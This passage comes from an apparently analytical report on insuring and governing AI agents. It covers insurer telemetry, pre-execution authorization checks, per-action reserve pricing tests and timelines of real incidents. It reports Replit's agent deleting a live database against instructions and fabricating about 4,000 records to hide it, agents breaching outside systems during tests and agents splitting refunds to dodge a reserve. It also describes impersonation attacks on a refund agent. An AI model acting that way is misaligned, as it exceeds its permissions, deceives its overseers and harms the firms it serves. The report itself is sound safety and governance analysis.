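Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. They say nobody should use it to price open-ended exploration, self-improving loops, or agents that set themselves new goals while running. For those uses, they would wait for narrower roles, explicit caps on cover or public arrangements for the risk. They also want the insurer to reassess an agent after a major model upgrade. If a customer moves a general coding agent into medical, financial or legal decisions without the insurer's agreement,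 the policy should change or lapse.

The refund agent would probably qualify, since it does one job with limited permissions. But its trace would look much the same on Friday evening as on Friday morning, so an insurer would need the returns policy and the order records to see that some of the refunds were wrong.

### Objections to monitoring by insurers

Deployers may not want to share this much. Trout and colleagues' list includes how a company structures the standing instructions to its model, which could reveal how the business works. They reply that providers could send anonymised summaries of an agent's output, and that insurers should offer meaningfully lower premiums to companies that allow deeper access. Summaries may be good enough for setting premiums, but they are less useful for catching a fault, because ten wrong refunds are easy to miss among 190 correct ones.

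The data can also hurt the company that shares it. Browne Jacobson expects disputes over missing logs, slow responses to alerts and problems that were already visible in the telemetry. If the retailer leaves Saturday's warning unread, the insurer might refuse to pay for what happens afterwards. But good records can also support a claim. According to National Law Review, Cowbell's planned AI policy covers agents that act without a required approval. A policyholder could use its approval records to show that the agent needed permission and never got it.

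Model providers would supply data about their own products, and they have reasons to make those products look safe. This conflict of interest is strongest when a policy excludes losses caused by the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. The provider's records could then determine whether the insurer pays or the deployer bears the loss, and might expose the provider to a lawsuit. Insurers could compare the records with data from cloud companies, the deployer's own logs and independent tests. Audits would also help, and Trout and colleagues expect them to continue for high-risk and unusual agents even after telemetry becomes available. Insurers still couldn't independently verify figures that only the provider logs, such as its count of blocked requests.

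Small firms may struggle to afford the first stage. Trout and colleagues admit that thorough underwriting of AI currently takes so much manual work that many customers would find it too expensive. They propose automating the work. Cyber insurers can now scan a company's security from outside in minutes, which has helped them sell more policies to small and medium-sized businesses. Usage data could also lower the price for a firm that rarely runs its agent, much as driving data can for someone who rarely drives. But an outside scan won't reveal that an agent misreads a clause about damaged goods. Until the second stage arrives, small firms will have to choose between an expensive audit and weaker cover.

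The most serious objection is that insurers could withdraw cover just when companies need it. A premium that rises with every sign of danger leaves the policyholder carrying much of the risk it wanted to insure. Many insurers could also see the same fault in a widely used model through telemetry on the same day, and they might all suspend cover at once. Trout and colleagues describe a similar withdrawal after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Borrowers then couldn't meet the insurance requirements in their bank loans, so commercial aircraft were grounded and major construction projects stopped.

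Insurers could agree in advance to give notice, allow time for repairs and keep covering losses during that period. This would protect policyholders, but insurers would have to keep covering an agent they know is faulty. At $500 an hour, losses during 30 days' notice to the retailer could reach $360,000 if nobody stopped the agent.

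## The case for checking each action before it happens

Even if an insurer spots the retailer's fault on Saturday and gives notice, the refund agent keeps running. Supporters of pre-execution checks want to check each refund after the agent proposes it but before any money moves. They argue that some of an agent's actions can't be undone, and that an agent can repeat a mistake faster than anyone can read the record of it.

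Mavračić gives the example of a device that monitors a patient's glucose at 2 a.m. and decides whether to administer insulin. Risk registers and later reviews cover the company behind the device but not that decision. A rule that runs alongside the device could hold back a risky dose and alert a clinician. Mavračić adds that nobody would hold a person accountable for exceeding limits no one had explained, so a company should define an agent's limits before anyone judges the agent's actions.

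Uchibeke (2026) complains in *Before the Tool Call* that agents have "passwords but no permission slips". The retailer's password lets its agent into the payment system, where the agent can issue any refund the system accepts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies complete mediation, an old principle of computer security under which a system checks every access as it happens instead of relying on a broad permission granted earlier.

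One reason to check each action is that outsiders can trick an agent into using its authority for them. A customer who cannot approve a refund might get the agent to approve it by pretending to write from the finance department, as in the red-team tests. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem.

Companies already give agents written instructions and restrict their tools. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, consider both useful but incomplete. Instructions make a bad action less likely, but they can't stop an agent that ignores them. Removing a tool prevents the agent from misusing it, but also from using it when the company needs it to.

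Supporters disagree about where the check should run. Mavračić wants agents to enforce their rules internally, because central platforms can't keep up with thousands of agents. Kaptein and colleagues want the check outside the agent, because an agent that can write code could bypass a check in its own software. Kaptein and colleagues have the better argument about security, and a separate program on the same device could also address Mavračić's concern about speed. Uchibeke, Kaptein and Khan have a commercial interest in the idea, since Uchibeke works for APort Technologies and Kaptein and Khan belong to Kyvvu, and both companies develop such checks.

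### From proposal to decision

Take a customer who asks for $180 back for a broken lamp. A pre-execution check would handle the refund as follows:

1. The agent proposes the refund by producing a request with the customer, the order, the amount and a reason. Software between the agent and the payment system holds the request.
2. The check reads the request and its context. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the context should include who gave the agent its authority, whether the instruction came from that person or from text the agent retrieved, whether anyone can reverse the action, and how much of the agent's budget is left.
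3. The check applies the rules. Uchibeke's example for refunds blocks a request if the amount exceeds the limit, the system doesn't support the currency, or the reason isn't on an approved list.
4. The check allows the refund, blocks it or refers it to a person. Some designs can also reduce it to something safer, such as a draft payment.
5. The check records the request and the decision.

Uchibeke's check uses no AI model, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds, which hardly matters to a retailer that issues a refund every 18 seconds. If the check breaks down, it blocks everything by default, so the retailer would issue no refunds until somebody repaired it. The design includes referral to a person, but Uchibeke's published software doesn't do it yet.

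These rules would have let through all 670 wrong refunds from the retailer's bad weekend, because each was below the limit, in the right currency and had an acceptable reason. Uchibeke acknowledges that the check doesn't protect against authorized actions with unintended effects. To catch this error, the check would have needed access to the order records and its own version of the damaged-goods clause, which somebody would have had to update on Friday evening. If the retailer had used an AI model to turn the new policy into rules, that model might have misread the same clause.

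A company can apply the same kind of rules to an agent's logs after the agent acts, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that this can only detect a violation. Checking logs is still the retailer's only option if it rents its agent from a firm that shares them but doesn't let customers intercept actions.

A check before the action also helps later investigators, because it can save evidence that they couldn't recreate. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a log that shows that an agent queried a database but not what it asked for or received, so nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke a rule about customer data. Their check, which also made its records hard to alter unnoticed, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

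But Nian and colleagues don't think a check during execution is enough by itself. It covers only the system it runs in, while an investigator can later combine evidence from several systems. In the refund case, they might compare the retailer's records with the model provider's.

### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Some violations become visible only when several actions are considered together. An agent that reads a customer's records may be doing its job, and so may an agent that e-mails someone outside the company. If it does one after the other, it may be leaking the records. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want each rule to take the agent's earlier steps into account. They write a rule as

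*π*(*A*, *P*, *s*, *Σ*),

where *A* is the agent, *P* is the list of steps it has taken so far, *s* is the action it proposes, and *Σ* is a shared record of what all the company's agents have done. The result is a number from 0 to 1, which is meant to be the probability that the action breaks the rule.

The shared record matters when agents work together. A bank may have one agent that advises on a confidential deal, another that trades shares, and a rule that keeps information about the deal away from trading. If the advisory agent delegates a task to the trading agent, the two may break the rule together even though each stays within its own permissions.

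The system then combines the results of *n* rules into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂) … (1 − *π*ₙ).

Suppose an agent has read data rated 3 out of 5 for sensitivity and now proposes to e-mail an outsider. A rule against leaks gives 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The agent has also used 40 of its 100 permitted steps, so a rule against overlong tasks gives 0.4. The combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. The company decides which scores let the action pass, which pause it to involve a person or send the agent a reminder, and which end the task.

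A score of 0.76 doesn't mean a 76% chance of a violation, because the formula treats the rules as independent, and Kaptein and colleagues admit that nobody yet has the data to turn such scores into probabilities. Adding rules also raises the score. Ten rules that each give 0.1 produce a score of 0.65, which might block an action that no single rule would block. This problem is smaller in practice, because most of the rules companies need have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a person approved an earlier step. Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments, so they can't say how often such rules would catch a violation.

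Rules that concern only the agent can be checked before it takes any action. Kaptein and colleagues would take a digital fingerprint of an agent's prompts and tools when the company registers it, and refuse to start a task if the fingerprint has changed. This could be the most useful check for the retailer. If the returns policy is part of the agent's prompt, Friday's upload would change the fingerprint, and the agent couldn't start new tasks until somebody registered the new version. If the agent looks up the policy in a separate document, the fingerprint would stay the same and the check would miss the fault.

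Limits on accumulated actions are harder to get right. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named such limits as one of the two main unresolved gaps, along with enforcement at the moment of action. If all the retailer's refunds average $50, the agent pays out 190 × 24 × $50 = $228,000 on a normal day, and the misread clause adds $12,000, or about 5%. A daily cap low enough to catch the fault would also stop legitimate refunds on any busy day.

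### Which rules software can enforce

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes four conditions for enforcing a rule while an agent runs. The system must be able to observe the relevant event before the agent acts. The rule must be determinate, meaning that it gives a clear answer. The business must be able to tolerate the interruption, and reviewing the action afterward must be too late. The table applies these conditions to three rules the retailer might want.

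| Condition | "Refunds above $200 need approval" | "Refund only what the returns policy allows" | "Never treat customers unfairly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable in advance | Yes, the request contains the amount | Partly; the order date is on file, but the state of the lamp may not be | Rarely, because unfairness usually shows only across many cases |
| Determinate | Yes | Yes for dates and prices, less so for "damaged" | No, it requires judgement |
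| Tolerable to enforce | Yes, if few refunds exceed $200 | Yes for a quick look-up | Hardly, since a person would have to consider nearly every refusal |
| Too late to review afterwards | Usually, because recovering the money is slow and costly | Usually, for the same reason | Often not, because the retailer can still pay a customer it wrongly refused |

The refund limit meets all four conditions. Koch reaches a similar result for an agent that buys supplies. A rule requiring human approval for purchases above €5,000 is highly enforceable, but a requirement to rank suppliers fairly is not. For fair ranking, Koch relies on the design of the ranking method, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

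Fairness can't be checked one action at a time, because any single refusal may look reasonable. An auditor has to compare approval rates across groups of customers, much as New York City's bias audits do for job applicants.

The retailer could replace the ban on unfair treatment with a rule that software can enforce, such as forbidding the agent to read a customer's nationality. But the agent could follow this rule and still refuse more refunds in poorer neighbourhoods. Koch warns about controls that reduce a broad requirement to a misleading rule of thumb.

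Cases are hardest when the harm is lasting but no clear rule exists. An agent that unfairly rejects a tenant may leave a family without a home, and an audit six months later can't undo that. Koch would send ambiguous, high-impact decisions like this to a person. The four conditions are one researcher's rules of thumb, and nobody has yet tested whether companies that follow them have fewer losses. They are still useful because they explain why the same company may need checks for one rule and audits for another.

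### A price for each action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) adds a price and a limited reserve to the check made before an action runs. The premium in Xu and colleagues' method rises with the risk of what the agent is doing, but Chen's price also determines whether the action can go ahead.

The agent has no passwords of its own. It sends each proposed action to software that sorts it into one of seven classes and estimates a price. If the reserve can cover the price, the software sets that amount aside and issues a permit for that action alone. The permit becomes invalid if the relevant data change before the action takes effect. If the reserve is too small, the software substitutes a safe default, a weaker action specified in the contract.

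| Class | Example at a retailer | If the reserve is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up an order | Goes ahead; the price is always zero |
| Additive write | Save an internal note | Goes ahead; the price is always zero |
| Low monetary | Issue a small coupon | Goes ahead; the price is always zero |
| Modifying write | Change an address | Record the change without making it |
| Destructive | Permanently delete an account | Log the proposal |
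| High monetary | Issue a large refund | Draft the payment for a person to approve |
| External commitment | E-mail a customer | Pause and refer it to a person |

The price depends on how much riskier the action is than its safe default:

*price* = *risk if the agent acts* − *risk if the safe default replaces the action* + *safety margin*.

The contract sets the safe default in advance so that a company can't pick whichever comparison makes its agent look cheapest. It also fixes the line between low and high monetary actions, which stops a company with a large reserve from reclassifying big refunds as small ones.

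The reserve shrinks with every priced action, even a harmless one. In return, Chen can prove that, with a probability set in the contract, the extra losses from an agent's actions will never exceed the amounts set aside for them. The proof assumes that the price estimates are nearly always high enough. If an agent takes 100 priced actions and the contract allows a 5% chance of failure overall, each estimate can have only a 0.05% chance of being too low. That would be very hard to verify for an action that agents seldom take.

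A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), proposes replacing annual liability cover with prices of this kind.

### A small refund and a large one

In one of Chen's tests, refunds up to $50 are free and each dollar above that costs 1.5 units of reserve. If the retailer used these prices, a $40 refund would go straight through. A $500 refund would cost

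1.5 × ($500 − $50) = 675 units.

With a reserve of 500 units, the software would draft the refund for a person to approve. With 1,000 units, it would issue the refund and have 325 left. A second $500 refund to the same customer would then use 750 units, so it would need approval.

An agent could try to avoid using the reserve by splitting the refund. In an early version of the system, ten $50 coupons each counted as a free action, so the agent could give away $500 without using any reserve. Chen fixed this by adding up all payments to the same customer within a set period. The first coupon is still free, but each of the other nine uses 75 units of reserve, for the same total of 675.

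With a reserve of 500, though, the agent would issue seven coupons worth $350 before the money ran out. Chen therefore prices the whole group before releasing any of it. This works if the software knows about all ten coupons from the start, but it's less clear how it would help if the agent decided on each one separately over several days.

A larger weakness is that Chen sets the units for an action by its size and kind, which don't show whether a customer was entitled to a refund. Most of the retailer's wrong refunds during its bad weekend went to different customers, so Chen's rule wouldn't add them up, and a wrong refund of $50 would use no units. The retailer could instead add up refunds to all customers, but the legitimate ones alone would then use more than 14,000 units an hour.

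### Four test settings

Chen tested the system in four settings and measured how much reserve it needed to let half of the agents' priced activity through. Large payments and outside commitments counted for more than small changes.

| Setting | Material | Reserve for half the activity | Average reserve to let everything through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Five invented customer-service scenarios | 289 | 520 |
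| Online shop | 30 recorded runs with 43 priced actions | 576 | 400 |
| Airline | 30 recorded runs with 48 priced actions | 1,014 | 1,032 |
| Database | 360 recorded runs by three models | 6,457 | 9,602 |

The database needed 22 times as much reserve as the refund setting. Chen attributes the order of the four settings to how hard their most serious actions are to reverse, since refunds are capped and a deleted table can't be recovered without a backup. But most of the gap reflects how much was at stake. As a share of the average reserve needed to let everything through, the figures range only from 56% in the refund setting to 144% in the online shop, a factor of 2.6. The shop's share exceeds 100% because a few runs needed far more than the average. The paper's text also puts the database figure above 8,000, which contradicts its table and would make it at least 28 times the refund figure.

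Chen's system performed best in the refund setting. The simulated losses include the cost of refusing customers who deserve a refund, so the system can't do well by blocking everything. Without any control, the average loss was $302. A simple limit on each action let about 75% of the activity through and reduced the average loss only to $287. Chen's system, with a reserve of 700, let 77% through and reduced it to $147. The improvement is large, but it comes from five scenarios that Chen designed.

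In the database setting, raising the reserve by 4% more than quadrupled the average loss. With a reserve of 6,250, agents could change some records but not delete tables, and the average loss was $227. With a reserve of 6,500, 53% of the runs carried out a destructive action, and the average loss was $947, compared with about $1,075 without any control. For the most dangerous action, deleting tables, the reserve therefore worked much like an on-off switch, and an ordinary ban would have had the same effect.

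The online shop and airline settings use old recordings of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a public test that simulates customer service. These recordings can show which actions the system would have blocked, but not what the agent would have tried next.

### The live database test

Chen also ran a live test in which GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed actions on a real database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but wasn't, and the other was to clean up old records. Chen ran each combination of model, task and settings five times, for 150 runs in total.

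With a reserve of 500, the system prevented every loss in all 30 runs. Those losses would have been $1,350 for the table and $700 for the records. The system priced the harmful actions at roughly 5,700 to 6,400 units, so a reserve of 500 could never have covered them. The test therefore shows that the software enforced its limit, but not that the prices were right. One of the 30 runs included a technical failure, which Chen kept in the count.

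The runs with a reserve of 6,500 are more informative because the system would let a model delete the table. Both GPT models deleted it in all five runs. DeepSeek deleted it in only two, and its average loss was $540, compared with $1,350 for the GPT models. An insurer might therefore want to charge different prices for different models under the same rules, though five runs are far too few to set those prices.

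The models also differed in how many more priced actions they proposed after the system first refused one. On the table task, GPT-5.4-mini proposed an average of 2.0 more and GPT-4.1-mini 1.0. On the records task the order reversed, with 1.2 for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.4 for GPT-4.1-mini. So a company can't assume that a model that soon stops proposing such actions after a refusal on one task will do the same on another.

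All this evidence comes from one author, who designed the system, chose its prices and ran the tests. The losses are simulated or assigned as part of the test, and no insurer has risked money at those prices. Chen suggests trying the system on a working agent platform, where a price set too low would cost someone real money.

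## How long detection, compensation and correction take

When no check blocks a harmful action, someone has to notice it, stop it, pay for it and change the practice behind it. The retailer's times for these steps were made up, but enough dates are known from real incidents to measure some of them. Times in the table are in days from the first harmful action unless otherwise noted. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

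| Case | First harmful action | Detection | Stopping | Compensation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | 11 November 2022 | 5 February 2023 at the latest (86 days) | Unknown | Tribunal order on 14 February 2024 (460 days); payment date unknown | Unknown |
| Wolf River Electric against Google | Unknown | Unknown; Wolf River noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024 | Unknown | Wolf River was still seeking it in spring 2026 | Unknown |
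| Replit's deleted database | 2025, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 12 August at the latest (54 days) | 15 September (34 days after detection) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July 2026 | Within 3 days | 2 days after detection | Unknown | OpenAI published a plan on 26 August (46 days); completion date unknown |
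| Anthropic's test breaches | April 2026 | Unknown; Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July (91 to 120 days) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google's test breaches | May 2026 | Unknown; Google confirmed them in September (93 to 152 days) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last column has no completed entry. Companies often announce that they will fix a fault, but an announcement doesn't show when the fix took effect everywhere the fault could recur.

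The Replit row is nearly empty because Trout and colleagues describe the case without dates. Replit's coding agent had instructions to make no changes, but it deleted a live database and then made up about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. Fake records can delay detection because someone who checks only whether the database has entries may not notice that the real ones are gone.

In the Anthropic and Google cases, AI models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, puts the number of companies in Google's case at three. The dates for both cases show how long the public waited to find out, but the companies and their victims may have known much earlier.

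We can't infer from these seven cases how long a typical deployer takes. The public knows about them because they reached the news or a court, while a company that fixes a fault in ten minutes has little reason to announce it. For example, if 990 of 1,000 deployers fix a fault within an hour and the other ten take 60 days, but only those ten make the news, the published average will be 60 days.

Only one of the cases, Replit, involves an agent in commercial use, and that case has no dates. The Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google breaches happened during AI companies' own tests, and the agent on the Medicare portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards. Air Canada's chatbot and Google's search summaries only produce text, so they aren't agents. The better documented cases still help show which steps take the most time.

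### 88 days at the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into a portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official e-mails and text messages.

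Nobody seems to have noticed the Medicare incident when it happened in June. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI went back through billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the incident. Without the July breach, it might have stayed hidden for much longer. OpenAI must have had some record of what its agent did in June, but nobody acted on it for up to 54 days.

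OpenAI then waited another 29 days before telling the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating first so it could give a detailed account. It now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The delay mattered because, although OpenAI could restrain its own agents, only Services Australia, which runs Medicare, could fix the weakness in the portal.

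The warning arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an e-mail address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours later. A weekend and tests to confirm that the weakness was real added further delay, and Services Australia took the portal offline at 6 p.m. on 15 September. By comparison, Trout and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that got into an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey in two hours.

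OpenAI documented the breach 54 days after it happened and sent the warning 29 days later. The portal went offline about five days after that, 88 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny counts 84 days from breach to warning instead of 83 because it starts on the United States date of the breach, 18 June, and ends on the Australian date of the warning.

The last 34 days depended on when a company chose to write and how often an agency read its mail, so a better AI model wouldn't have shortened them. Trout and colleagues point out that air accident investigators almost always study such organisational decisions as well as the immediate technical failure. By mid-September, OpenAI had set itself a limit of 12 business days for reporting incidents that need a minor investigation, according to press reports that a government staffer passed on. Under that rule, it would have reported this incident by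 28 August.

The government was also slow to share the news internally. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the e-mail. Services Australia had classed the incident as low impact, which may explain the lack of urgency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's part in the delay, telling its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

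The delay may have done little damage this time, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records or kept its access. But for those 88 days, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

### Waiting for compensation

In late 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Some former customers said that, according to Google, the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that no government had ever sued Wolf River.

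Wolf River sued Google for defamation on 11 March 2025 over statements it attributed to autocomplete and AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows with its search results. The company also asked the court to order their removal, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025), so it was still trying to stop the harm several months after discovering it.

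Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) gave Google 21 days to respond. Google then moved the case to a federal court, where the judge scheduled a pretrial conference for 23 July, according to the legal news service Mealey's (*Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview*, 2025). By that date, 134 days after Wolf River sued, the case was still in its preliminary stages.

In spring 2026, more than a year after it sued Google, Wolf River was still seeking over $110 million, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The complaint alleges $25 million in lost sales for 2024 alone, an average of about $68,000 a day. But Minnesota Lawyer described the cancelled contracts as worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a court found Google liable, it would still have to work out how many customers left because of the false statements and what each would have spent.

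Other defamation cases over AI output have moved slowly. The activist Robby Starbuck also sued Google, and a Delaware court did not allow his case to proceed until July 2026, according to the OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026).

Courts can order a company to stop doing something before they decide what it owes. Two Munich publishers complained that AI Overview had falsely linked them to scams, and that Google hadn't responded properly to their cease-and-desist letter. A regional court issued a temporary injunction forbidding Google from repeating the false claims, according to Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. For a business losing customers every day, an order like this may be worth more than damages several years later.

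Air Canada's chatbot led to a much smaller claim, whose result is known. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued their ticket. Another page on Air Canada's website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew, and applied for the discount on 17 November.

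In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of its chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023. Three days later, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but it didn't pay. On 14 February 2024, 371 days after that admission, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars within two weeks.

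Finding the error took up little of the delay, because Air Canada had admitted it a year earlier. The remaining dispute was over liability. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what a chatbot told customers, and the tribunal replied that a company is responsible for everything on its website.

The tribunal exists to settle small disputes quickly and cheaply. It held no oral hearing, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The ruling doesn't give the date Moffatt filed the claim, so we can't tell how much of that year the tribunal took.

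The award included $36.14 in interest on damages of $650.88, for 454 days. That is about 4.5% a year, a reasonable return on savings but much less than credit card interest. Borrowing the same amount on a card at 20% for that period would have cost Moffatt about $160. The tribunal also awarded $125 for its fees, but nothing for the months Moffatt spent writing e-mails.

### A quick repair at Hugging Face

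Hugging Face uses language models to sort through security data from its own systems, and they flagged the breach by connecting several signals, according to SecurityBrief UK. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The attack took place on 11 July, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's response on 16 July, so the intrusion lasted between two and five days.

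OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. According to the timeline in the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI began investigating the related attack inside its own network on 19 July. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI only then understood that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

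So Hugging Face contained the attack at least four days before the agents' operator knew about it. It was monitoring its own systems and could shut out an intruder without identifying it. Services Australia also had the authority to shut its portal, but it needed a warning from outside. A company that other people's agents might attack is therefore much safer monitoring its own systems well than relying on the agents' operators to warn it.

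OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), but a full explanation took longer. On 26 August, 46 days after the attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked the two nonprofits to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore couldn't cover why OpenAI needed another week to connect the attack to its own agents.

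Hugging Face warned its customers within a week and marked what it didn't yet know, which gave them a chance to protect themselves. The notice was incomplete, and the company added a detailed timeline and findings about customer content on 27 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 30 July it corrected what it had written in a later account about the role of other organisations. OpenAI could cite this as a reason to finish an investigation before telling anyone, but the early warning seems worth the later corrections. OpenAI could have sent Australia the same kind of notice in August.

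OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat includes tighter limits on network access, better monitoring and alerts, and a central process for responding to incidents. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the safeguards OpenAI uses for its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, much of the remedy existed before the attack, but OpenAI hadn't applied it to its research systems. Extending an existing safeguard should take less time than inventing one, though OpenAI would still have to find every system that lacks it.

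### What late detection costs

The cost of delay is easy to work out for a fault that loses money at a steady rate. Suppose a new fault makes the retailer's agent overpay 2% of its refunds by $150 each. At 200 refunds an hour, the retailer loses $600 an hour on four wrong refunds. The table assumes that every check detects the fault and that somebody then stops the agent at once.

| Time between checks | Average loss | Largest loss |
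|---|---|---|
| One minute | $5 | $10 |
| One day | $7,200 | $14,400 |
| One quarter (90 days) | $648,000 | $1,296,000 |

The averages are half the maximums because a fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two checks. With quarterly audits, a fault runs for 45 days on average before the next audit.

To keep the loss to $10, the check has to find the fault before any customer receives a wrong refund, for example by running the agent on test cases every minute. A check that compares refunds with order records after payment can't find the fault until the first mistake. At four mistakes an hour, the first comes after 15 minutes on average and costs $150.

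A daily review can also miss the fault. The agent issues 4,800 refunds a day, and an employee who reads 20 of them at random has a one-in-three chance of seeing a wrong one. Finding the fault would take three reviews on average. If the fault began just after a review, the retailer would have lost about $43,000 by then, three times the figure in the table. To have a 95% chance of finding the fault on the first day, the employee would have to read 149 refunds.

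If the retailer again needs three hours to stop the agent, checking every minute instead of every hour reduces the largest possible loss only from $2,400 to $1,810. Letting the clerk cut off the agent's access immediately would reduce that loss by $1,800 and probably cost less than the more frequent checks.

At this rate, if the retailer took as long as OpenAI and Services Australia did, it would lose $777,600 in the 54 days before detection and another $489,600 in the 34 days before anyone stopped the agent. With Hugging Face's delay of two to five days, it would lose between $28,800 and $72,000 in total.

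This arithmetic doesn't apply to a single action that does all its damage at once, such as the deletion at PocketOS. Even a check every minute would probably have come too late to prevent it.

### How old claims data is when underwriters get it

Once an insurer has settled a claim, analysts can compare it with others, and underwriters can change their questions or prices. Trout and colleagues note that claims data can take a year or more to reach that stage.

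Agents keep changing in the meantime. Suppose an agent causes a loss in January 2027, the data reaches underwriters in January 2028, and they use it to price a one-year policy starting that month. If the length of task that agents can handle keeps doubling every four months, agents will handle tasks 8 times as long when the policy begins as when the loss occurred, and 64 times as long when the policy ends in January 2029.

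Risk doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate. If the refund agent still does the same short job in 2029, the insurer can probably still learn something useful from a two-year-old claim about wrong refunds. But if the retailer also uses the newer abilities to let its agent negotiate with suppliers, the old claims won't include losses from bad contracts.

Old data can make a premium too high as well as too low. In AIUC's indices for 2023 to 2025, AI usage grew much faster than incidents. An insurer using the previous year's number of incidents would have expected half as many as occurred, while one using the previous year's rate per unit of usage would have expected more than twice as many as occurred. The indices are noisy, but they suggest that an insurer can't correct for old data just by adding a safety margin.

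Insurers could get some of the information sooner from other sources. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach was public after 46 days, much sooner than claims data would normally reach underwriters. Such reports help insurers understand causes, but insurers also need to know what an incident cost.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured report before settling any major claim. The report would cover the system's design, the circumstances of the failure, and the agent's errors in observing, reasoning or acting. Separating these causes matters because an agent could issue the same wrong refund after a badly written instruction or a hostile message from a customer, and the two problems need different repairs.

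If the report is due only at settlement, it could arrive as late as the payment. An insurer that waited for settlement would still have learned nothing from Wolf River's case by spring 2026, more than a year after the company noticed its customers leaving. Insurers would learn faster if policyholders had to submit a first version within a few weeks of the incident and correct it later, as Hugging Face did with its public account.

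## Whether insurers' checks make insured firms safer

Faster reports would help insurers learn from incidents, but an insured firm becomes safer only if its insurer turns those lessons into requirements and the firm follows them. Supporters of after-the-fact accountability and supporters of continuous monitoring both expect this to happen. If they are wrong, insurance pays for harm but does little to prevent it. It could also make harm more likely through moral hazard, since firms may take less care when an insurer covers their losses.

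### The dispute over regulation by insurance

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers are often better than governments at collecting the information behind safety standards, and could give people better incentives to follow them. A condensed version from the Cato Institute adds that regulators' pay doesn't depend on their performance. An insurer has a more direct interest, since it saves money on every claim it prevents after selling a policy.

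*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples for and against the idea that insurers improve safety. In the favourable ones, US car insurers ran crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and insurers lobbied to make airbags mandatory in new cars. Trout says his employer, AIUC, didn't fund the research.

Two law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, are much more sceptical. One of their arguments, as Trout reports it, is that insurers have little reason to spend money making customers safer if they expect to lose those customers to competitors. If an insurer spends $1 million helping its customers run their AI agents more safely, a rival that spent nothing can offer them a lower premium at renewal, because they are now safer. Abraham and Schwarcz do accept that insurers specialising in one industry can be quite effective.

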